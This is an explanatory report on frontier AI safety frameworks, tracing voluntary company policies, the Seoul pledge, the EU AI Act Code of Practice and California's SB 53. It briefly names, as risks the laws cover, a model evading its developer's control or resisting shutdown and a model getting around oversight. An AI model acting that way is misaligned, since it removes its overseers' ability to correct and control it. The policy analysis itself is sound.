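# Legally required safety frameworks for frontier AI under the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

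## Safety frameworks before the law required them

A safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models explains how it tests them for severe risks, which test results would require it to strengthen its protections, and who in the company decides. It covers "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones of their time. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, for example, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

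Companies began writing safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023. The European Union (from August 2025) and California (from January 2026) have since brought them under law for the largest developers. Both adopted a form the companies had already developed.

### From a threshold to a decision

A developer starts by defining a capability threshold, which is a capability that would make a model more dangerous. Almost every framework covers biological weapons. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, set one such threshold at the ability to significantly help a person with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

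METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research group that evaluates AI models, describes how Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

If a model has reached the threshold, or might have, the developer needs two kinds of safeguards. The first keeps users from getting the dangerous help: training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations, and restricting access. The second protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

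METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) sets out what a developer should do in this case. If the developer cannot prevent the misuse, it should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot protect the weights, it should secure them as well as it can and build no more models with such capabilities until its security is adequate.

In February 2025, Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards, and in May it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards in place, according to Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Anthropic had not shown that the model crossed the threshold for the safeguards, but applied them because it could not rule that out. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also strengthened safeguards on new models that year because their tests could not rule out that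 the models could help with biological weapons, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update*.

Not every framework includes all of these steps. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, all describe deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a way of updating the document, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Seven address elicitation, which means testing a model hard enough that the result does not understate what it can do. Without it, a threshold may be of little use, because weak testing can miss that a model is near it.

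### How the practice began

The idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals, which had been advising several parties on what it named "responsible scaling policies". It wanted each policy to answer five questions:

- Which observed capabilities would make it unsafe to continue?
- Which protections are needed to contain the risk?
- How will the developer catch warning signs in time?
- Will it pause if protections fall behind?
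- How can outsiders tell whether it is keeping its word?

Safety frameworks appealed partly because people who disagreed about AI could agree on them. Those who expected catastrophe would get a commitment to stop if tests found danger, and those who thought the worry premature would lose nothing as long as the tests found none. This depended on good tests, and METR acknowledged that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught real warning signs without constant false alarms.

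METR wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI", and that it did not intend these policies to replace regulation. It revised that paragraph a month after publication because readers worried that the original wording would be taken to mean the opposite. METR also worried that careful developers might slow down while careless ones continued, so it proposed an escape clause. A developer could continue past its own limits if rivals posed an unacceptable danger and the developer had tried everything else, but it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

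Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with the approach. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories, with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic placed its models at the time at level 2. It had not yet written the level 4 safeguards, but promised to do so before any model reached level 3. Anthropic also committed, in a companion statement titled *Responsible Capability Scaling*, to pause development or delay release whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models.

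OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. The framework rated each model's risk, before and after safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would deploy only models rated medium or lower after safeguards, and continue developing only those rated high or lower. OpenAI called its estimates of where these levels lay "speculative".

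Google DeepMind was the third company to publish a framework, on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described "critical capability levels" and early-warning tests meant to detect when a model was approaching one. Its rule for responding was looser than OpenAI's. The company would apply a plan of safeguards that took into account "the overall balance of benefits and risks", which left much to its judgement at the time.

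All three companies could revise their documents at any time, and all three have done so. OpenAI's 2025 version no longer tracks persuasion, which was one of its four risk areas in 2023. Google DeepMind tightened its definitions in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and added a new kind of capability level in April 2026. Revision is not a fault in itself, given how fast the models change, but it left each company in charge of changing the commitments meant to restrain it.

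### The Seoul pledge

The practice spread well beyond three companies on 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind's announcement. At an international summit on AI in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, here called the Seoul pledge. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Magic, MiniMax, NVIDIA and 01.AI joined later. The UK government's official page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), last recorded additions on 7 February 2025.

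Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments (2024), each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It would assess its models' risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds beyond which a risk became intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and describe the safeguards that would keep risks below them. "In the extreme", if no safeguards could do that, it would not develop or deploy the model. Signatories also promised to assign staff and resources to the work and to report publicly on how they were carrying it out, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive details.

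The promise was strong on paper, stronger than some of the frameworks that came out of it. But the two governments announced it as a set of "voluntary commitments", with no statute, penalty or inspector behind them, and no procedure for dealing with a signatory that did nothing. The companies also made the decisive judgements themselves, each setting its own thresholds with input from "trusted actors" and deciding whether its models stayed below them. They could change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained why in public.

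There was already some reason to doubt such promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) noted that four developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, to let the British government test models before release, but that three had reportedly not yet done so. The magazine asked the responsible British ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

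Signatories could meet the deadline with a framework they had already published. In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), issued on 7 February, OpenAI cited the framework it had published fourteen months earlier and promised a revision later in the year. Missing the deadline had no legal consequence, and by METR's count eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework of this kind in December 2025.

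### Why lawmakers stepped in

California had tried to legislate before the Paris deadline arrived. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety protocols, outside audits and a new state board, with heavy penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it looked only at the largest models and rested on too little evidence, though he agreed with its author that "safety protocols must be adopted". He then asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of what California should do instead. (Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar will join it as Chief Global Affairs Officer.)

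The study was published on 17 June 2025 with the motto "trust but verify". Bommasani and colleagues wanted policy to draw on developers' expertise, because developers know more about their models than anyone else. They also wanted outsiders to be able to check developers' claims through published information, independent evaluators, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. They cited tobacco and oil companies that had withheld or misrepresented what they knew about the harm their products did, but were careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies. They reserved judgement on safety frameworks, writing that "only time" would show whether the companies' declarations came with real accountability. They did not endorse any particular bill.

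California's legislature gave its reasons in the text of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. It concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised.

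Inconsistent safety documents are hard to compare and can also mislead readers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, noted that the safety reports companies issue with new models vary so much in depth that some models can falsely appear safer than others. A company that publishes worrying test results may then look worse than one that publishes nothing. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, presented the bill as turning existing voluntary commitments into law to "establish a level playing field". METR had raised much the same concern two years earlier.

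SB 53 implements the "trust" half of the motto more fully than the "verify" half. An earlier version would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* nonetheless describes the act as an attempt to turn years of corporate promises into commitments the state can monitor and enforce.

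### Two legal routes

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and adds further duties for the most capable models. A developer can sign the Code of Practice to show that it complies, and the Code's safety and security chapter calls for a framework. California's SB 53 instead puts the duty to publish a framework directly into statute. The SB 53 dates in the timeline below come from *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin.

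- **21 May 2024:** Sixteen companies make the Seoul pledge.
- **1 August 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force.
- **September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **February 2025:** The Seoul pledge falls due at the Paris summit.
- **17 June 2025:** California's expert group publishes its report.
- **July 2025:** The EU publishes its Code of Practice.
- **August 2025:** The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
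- **29 September 2025:** Governor Newsom signs SB 53.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a similar law.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **August 2026:** The European Commission gains the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.
- **1 January 2027:** California's first official reports on safety incidents, whistleblowers and the law's own definitions fall due.

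### Training compute, or who has to comply

California and the EU both identify frontier models chiefly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. California's threshold is 10^26 operations. A chip doing 10^15 operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to reach it, and ten thousand such chips running without a break would take about 116 days. The threshold is a total, although the committee's analysis mistakenly gives it in operations "per second".

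Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities, which they would presumably rather regulate directly. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists, and even then the tests are disputable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that progress in AI has come mostly from spending more resources on training, so the most advanced models at any moment are generally those that took the most compute. California has told its Department of Technology to favour definitions that a developer can apply before training begins, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two because a developer has to plan and pay for it in advance, but outsiders often have to estimate it.

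The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower than California's, at 10^25 operations, so a model can count as one of the most capable under EU rules and still fall outside California's law. European regulators may also consider other measures, such as the size of the training data or the number of business users. California requires frameworks only from developers whose corporate group also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It counts the compute used to modify an earlier model, which makes it harder for developers to stay under the threshold by building a model in stages.

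Compute is becoming a worse stand-in for capability, though. Bommasani and colleagues pointed to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that a given level of performance now takes less compute to reach. They also noted that many recent gains come from letting models compute for longer while answering, which a count of training operations doesn't include. Newsom had raised a version of this objection in his veto, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones. The legislature partly accepted this, finding that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. For now, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, with its first review due by 1 January 2027. It can propose a different threshold or a different measure, but only the legislature can adopt it.

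## How the EU Code of Practice requires a framework

The requirement to have a safety framework comes from the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Article 55 of the AI Act, which sets the duties for the most capable models, obliges developers to control severe risks but does not mention safety frameworks. A developer that signs the Code's safety and security chapter also agrees to write down how it will control those risks and to give the document to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises the developer.

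### The duties in the AI Act

The Act covers any developer that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The harm may be to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is much broader than OpenAI's definition of "severe harm".

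Under Article 51, the law presumes a model belongs in this group once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate other models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the two weeks can start before the model exists. The developer may argue in its notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

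Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives four duties under Article 55. The developer must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
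- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The number of developers covered depends on the compute threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to comply. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or give developers a quick way to contest it. The Commission can change the threshold, but it was still 10^25 in July 2026.

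### Signing the Code, or taking another route

Article 55 gives little idea of how much testing or security is enough. European standards bodies would normally supply that detail, but they can take years. The technology policy think tank interface describes the Code as a way to fill this gap until standards are ready, "more or less a manual for compliance" that also shows how the Commission is likely to interpret the Act.

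Independent experts drafted the Code in three chapters, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

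Signing the Code has practical advantages. When the European Commission invited developers to sign, it promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, which makes the Commission's demands more predictable. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory that had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing would not necessarily have broken the Code, and the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith.

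Signing the Code does not settle whether a developer has complied with the Act, however. European product law often relies on "harmonised standards", and a company that meets one is presumed to have met the legal duty behind it. Adhering to the Code creates no such presumption. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states at the outset that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Developers may rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard for these duties appears.

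A developer that does not sign the Code still has all four duties under Article 55. It must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Commission expects such a developer to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's measures. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) predicts closer scrutiny and more paperwork for these developers.

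A non-signatory therefore has no explicit duty to write a safety framework. But if it compares itself with the Code, as the Commission suggests, it has to explain what it does in place of a framework. The Code will probably influence what the AI Office expects even from developers that have rejected it.

### What the framework must contain

The chapter requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, and its glossary defines that term as going beyond the best practice that developers already accept. A signatory can't satisfy this indefinitely with a document that was good when it was written. The framework must describe, at a high level, how the developer assesses and reduces systemic risk, and it must include:

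- the points during a model's life at which the developer will run extra, lighter tests, such as after a certain amount of training;
- the criteria by which it decides whether a risk is acceptable, including risk tiers, with its reasons for choosing them;
- the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- a forecast of when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far;
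- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model, and how;
- who is responsible for managing the risks;
- how it will update the framework and approve the new version.

A risk tier is much like the capability threshold in a voluntary policy. The developer must define its tiers by what the model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Anthropic's older threshold for help with biological weapons could serve as a risk tier if Anthropic can measure it.

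Signatories must set tiers for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control, which means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; and "harmful manipulation", which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework three months before the Code listed manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to fundamental rights, but may use different criteria where tiers don't suit the risk.

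Every signatory must leave a safety margin when it compares a model with the risk tiers in its framework. The margin must allow for tests that miss some of the model's capabilities, improvements made after testing, and users who get around the safeguards. Some of the frameworks METR compared did not address the possibility that tests would miss capabilities.

The developer may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must first reduce them to an acceptable level. That can mean adding safeguards, restricting access, holding back the release or withdrawing a model already on sale, followed by a new assessment. The measure contains no exception, like the one METR proposed in 2023, for a developer whose competitors continue despite the risks.

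All of this depends on what "acceptable" means, and the chapter leaves the developer to define it. The chapter sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe, and a developer may express its estimates as numbers or in words such as "moderate" or "critical". Two signatories could therefore accept quite different levels of risk and both follow the chapter. But each has to justify its criteria to a regulator that can question them, whereas under the Seoul pledge a developer mostly had to satisfy only itself.

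The rules on responsibility are more specific. Samwald and colleagues describe an arrangement that counts as sufficient, although a developer may choose another:

- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and has no responsibility for research or products.
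- Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the system works.

Smaller companies can use a simpler version. I think the third role matters most here because it separates the person who checks a model from the people who need it to ship.

### When the framework is due

A framework is "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the developer's own procedures require. Most deadlines run from confirmation, from the notification to the Commission, or from the model's release in the EU.

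| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission about the model | Two weeks after it meets the condition for systemic risk, or after the developer learns that it will |
| Confirm the framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release |
| Give the AI Office the unredacted framework | Five business days after confirmation |
| Give the AI Office a report on the model | By the day of release |
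| Review the framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |
| Give the AI Office an updated framework | Five business days after confirming the update |

A developer that notifies the Commission on 15 September has until 13 October to confirm its framework. If it wants to release the model on 20 October, the deadline is 6 October instead, and the AI Office must receive the framework about a week before release. The AI Office can raise objections, but it does not license the model, and the chapter does not require the developer to wait for an answer before releasing it.

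A separate model report applies the framework to a particular model, gives test results, and justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable. A signatory may deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office has an interim version and believes the signatory is acting in good faith. Signatories must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

Each year, the developer reviews whether its framework is adequate for its current models and for what it expects to do over the next 12 months. It also checks whether it has followed the framework, and lists each lapse and the reason for it. If it sees a risk of future lapses, it must plan how to prevent them. A serious incident, a near miss or a marked change in a model's abilities can trigger an earlier review.

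The duty to notify the AI Office covers the framework and its updates but does not mention the review, although a record of a company's own lapses would be valuable to a regulator. The Commission can demand further information when it needs it to assess compliance, but it may have to know about the review to request it.

### Giving the framework to the AI Office is not publishing it

A signatory must always give its framework to the AI Office, but must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Even then, it may remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

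The chapter does not specify when publication becomes necessary for these purposes, and it sets no deadline. It also does not specify who decides, so in practice the developer makes the first judgement. The wording supports the argument that publication is nearly always necessary, since outside researchers can spot mistakes and companies that build on a model need to know its risks. It also supports a developer's reply that its own staff and the AI Office can assess the risks without the public's help.

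A signatory is also exempt from publishing a summary of its framework if all its models are "similarly safe or safer" than models that qualify as safe references. A reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication or have gone through the full risk assessment, and the developer must know it well enough to make the comparison. The newer model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from trivial differences, and must raise no materially different danger. A company that keeps releasing more capable models will struggle to meet these conditions, so the exemption matters less for the leading developers than the vague word "necessary" does.

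Outsiders may therefore find no document even from a developer that does everything the Code requires. The AI Office could hold a detailed framework, but the law's confidentiality rules prevent it from passing on trade secrets. Developers that signed the Seoul pledge promised to publish a framework, but the pledge gave no regulator the right to see the full version. A developer that signed both could comply with the Code and still break its pledge by not publishing a framework.

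Confidentiality lets a developer tell the AI Office about security weaknesses that it could not sensibly publish. But if the AI Office is the only outside reader, outside scrutiny depends heavily on whether it has enough capable staff. In July 2025, the chairs who had led the drafting called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit. A year later the unit had 38, according to a Commission official interviewed in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed 38 more employees for the AI Office as a whole, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

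### Dates, powers and fines

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the European Commission had no power to enforce them. Instead, the AI Office discussed with developers how they assess and reduce risks, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says it intends to continue them.

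The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the next day. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

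Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. This deadline does not apply to newer models, so a company that has released one cannot wait until 2027 to adopt a framework.

The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, withholds information or supplies misleading information, refuses access to a model, or ignores a measure the Commission has requested. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

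These fines are for breaches of the Act, and the Code does not add any of its own. If a signatory ignored its framework, the Commission would have to show that it had also failed in a duty under the Act, such as the duty to mitigate systemic risks. Ignoring the framework could be strong evidence of that failure. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

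The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law postponed many rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as certain systems used in regulated products, but not the rules for frontier models. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, leaves the 10^25 threshold, Article 55, the dates for general-purpose models and the maximum fines unchanged.

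It did remove the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a formal legal act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Lawmakers considered such approval unnecessary because codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission now has to assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result, and developers can rely on a code it finds adequate.

### Who has signed

In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories to the whole Code. The best-known developers among them were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Cohere, IBM and many smaller companies had also signed. The safety and security chapter may never be relevant to some of the smaller companies, but the list does not show which signatories have models with systemic risk.

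xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It has the same commitments on its framework as the other signatories, but must find another way to show that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code, and Soares reported that it still had not done so on 30 July 2026. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. The second objection has some basis on frameworks, since Article 55 contains nothing about forecasts, risk tiers or a board committee. But somebody has to work out what the Act's requirement to "assess and mitigate" risks involves. Meta remains free to propose its own answer, though it has to satisfy the Commission for any model with systemic risk that it supplies in the EU.

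Of the twenty companies that made the Seoul pledge, nine have signed at least the safety and security chapter. Meta, NVIDIA, Samsung and Zhipu.ai are among those that have not. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three leading Chinese developers that never made the pledge, have not signed it either.

Developers can also respond to European rules by releasing models late in the EU, or not at all. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 study by the AI governance research centre GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic since 2018. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Regulation, mostly data protection law, appeared to be the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases across both markets. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, and no publicly released model came late to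 either market in the first five months of 2026. However, the data end in May 2026, before the Commission could fine anyone.

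## How California's SB 53 requires a framework

SB 53 added section 22757.12 to California's Business and Professions Code, which requires the largest developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Developers cannot avoid this requirement by declining to sign a code of practice. The act lets them decide nearly all of the framework's content, but makes it illegal for them to depart from what they have written.

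### Which developers the act covers

SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a model above the 10^26 threshold, or who has started training one and intends to pass it. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or have the same controlling owner.

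Suppose a hypothetical company, Larkfield, trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. It then uses another 4 × 10^25 on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, later rounds of training that shape how the model behaves. Under the act, every round counts, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and Larkfield is a frontier developer. If it planned the later rounds from the start, it became a frontier developer as soon as training began.

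Larkfield had $180 million in revenue in 2026, and the parent company that controls it had $400 million. Their combined $580 million makes Larkfield a large frontier developer in 2027. Its own revenue would have left it in the lower tier. If the parent's revenue had been $300 million, the total would have been $480 million and Larkfield would not have needed a framework in 2027, however capable its model. A company with $50 billion in revenue that has never used more than 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model is in neither tier.

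The revenue threshold was originally $100 million, which Larkfield would have exceeded on its own revenue, without its parent's. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill in its final form, lists the increase among thirteen changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

The developer must itself have used the computing power, so a company that downloads someone else's finished model and adds a little training appears to fall outside the act.

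Frontier developers in the lower tier have lighter duties. They must publish a basic report with each new model, report serious incidents, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. However, the act's penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so the act provides no fine for a smaller one that fails to publish its report.

### What the framework must describe

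The framework has to deal with "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
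- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This is much narrower than the EU's "systemic risk". It leaves out large-scale manipulation and harm to fundamental rights. It also seems to leave out a cyberattack in which criminals direct the model at every step, even if the attack does $2 billion of damage, because humans are overseeing the model. And it excludes risk from information that anyone could find in much the same form outside an AI model.

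The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing whether a model has reached them;
- applying mitigations according to the test results;
- reviewing the tests and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
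- using outsiders to assess the risks and the mitigations;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new public report;
- protecting unreleased model weights against theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- governing itself so that staff carry all this out;
- managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

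Most of these were already common in voluntary policies. The act requires developers to describe their approach to each one but sets no minimum for any. According to the committee's analysis, the bill requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. On that reading, a developer that uses no outside testers could comply by disclosing that.

Unlike the EU Code, SB 53 contains no rule against releasing a dangerous model. But if a developer promises in its framework not to release one, the act makes that promise enforceable.

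### Why a vague promise is safer than a precise one

Section 22757.12 requires a developer to write a framework, publish it on its website, implement it, and comply with it. To implement the framework, the developer has to set up the staff and procedures it describes. The duty to comply means that the developer's conduct is judged against its own framework, and the developer is liable to a penalty if it falls short.

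Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework to have an outside laboratory repeat its biological weapons tests before every release, and to wait for the results. A rival, Osmond, promises to "involve external experts where appropriate". Both companies fall behind schedule, and each releases a model that no outsider has tested.

Larkfield has broken its framework, and the state's Attorney General needs little more than the release date and the laboratory's empty file to prove it. Against Osmond, the Attorney General would have to show that outside testing was "appropriate", which Osmond's framework lets the company decide. Both companies exposed the public to the same risk, but Larkfield is in more legal danger because it promised more, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to adopt Osmond's wording.

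There are some limits to this. A framework that omitted one of the ten matters, or included almost nothing about thresholds, might not count as a "compliant document", and a large developer can be fined for failing to publish one. The act also directs courts to interpret it liberally to serve its purposes. Osmond must disclose with each release the extent to which outside evaluators took part, so researchers and customers would at least learn that none had.

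But the act does not specify how much detail is enough. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, listed the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still had to make. The report defends the law's general approach, arguing that AI changes quickly and that legislating too early may entrench the wrong rules. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules.

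That is a reasonable case for not writing tests into a statute, but it depends on companies disclosing something specific, and the duty to comply with what they disclose gives them a reason to be vague. This is a practical problem, since by February 2026 a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its framework required, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### Changing the framework and hiding parts of it

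A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. For example, a developer that removes a commitment to outside testing from its framework on 1 March has until 31 March to publish the new version and its reasons.

The state does not have to approve the change, and the act does not prohibit a developer from weakening its framework. It also does not define "material" or specify which version binds the developer during the 30 days, when the public may be able to read only the old one. Larkfield could therefore abandon its promise shortly before a release that would have broken it. It would have to publish a reason, which could be embarrassing, but the act sets no standard for judging that reason.

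A developer may redact what it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Unlike the EU Code, SB 53 does not require the developer to give any agency the full text. The Attorney General could presumably seek the missing passages in an investigation or lawsuit, but would first need a reason to investigate or sue.

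### Public reports and misleading statements

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic version contains mostly information that a product page would include: the release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, any restrictions on those uses, the developer's website, and a way to contact the developer.

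A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to fulfil its framework. Outsiders can use these summaries to compare the framework with what the company did for a particular model. The developer may include the information in a system card, the longer safety document that many companies already issue with a model.

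A developer must publish a report only when it makes a model available to someone else, and not when it does so mainly for development or evaluation. For internal use, the developer must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk. It must send these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to the office. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal models.

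The act also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also must not make such statements about whether they are implementing and following their frameworks. The ban applies outside official documents too, so a statement in an executive's interview or a company blog post could violate it. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

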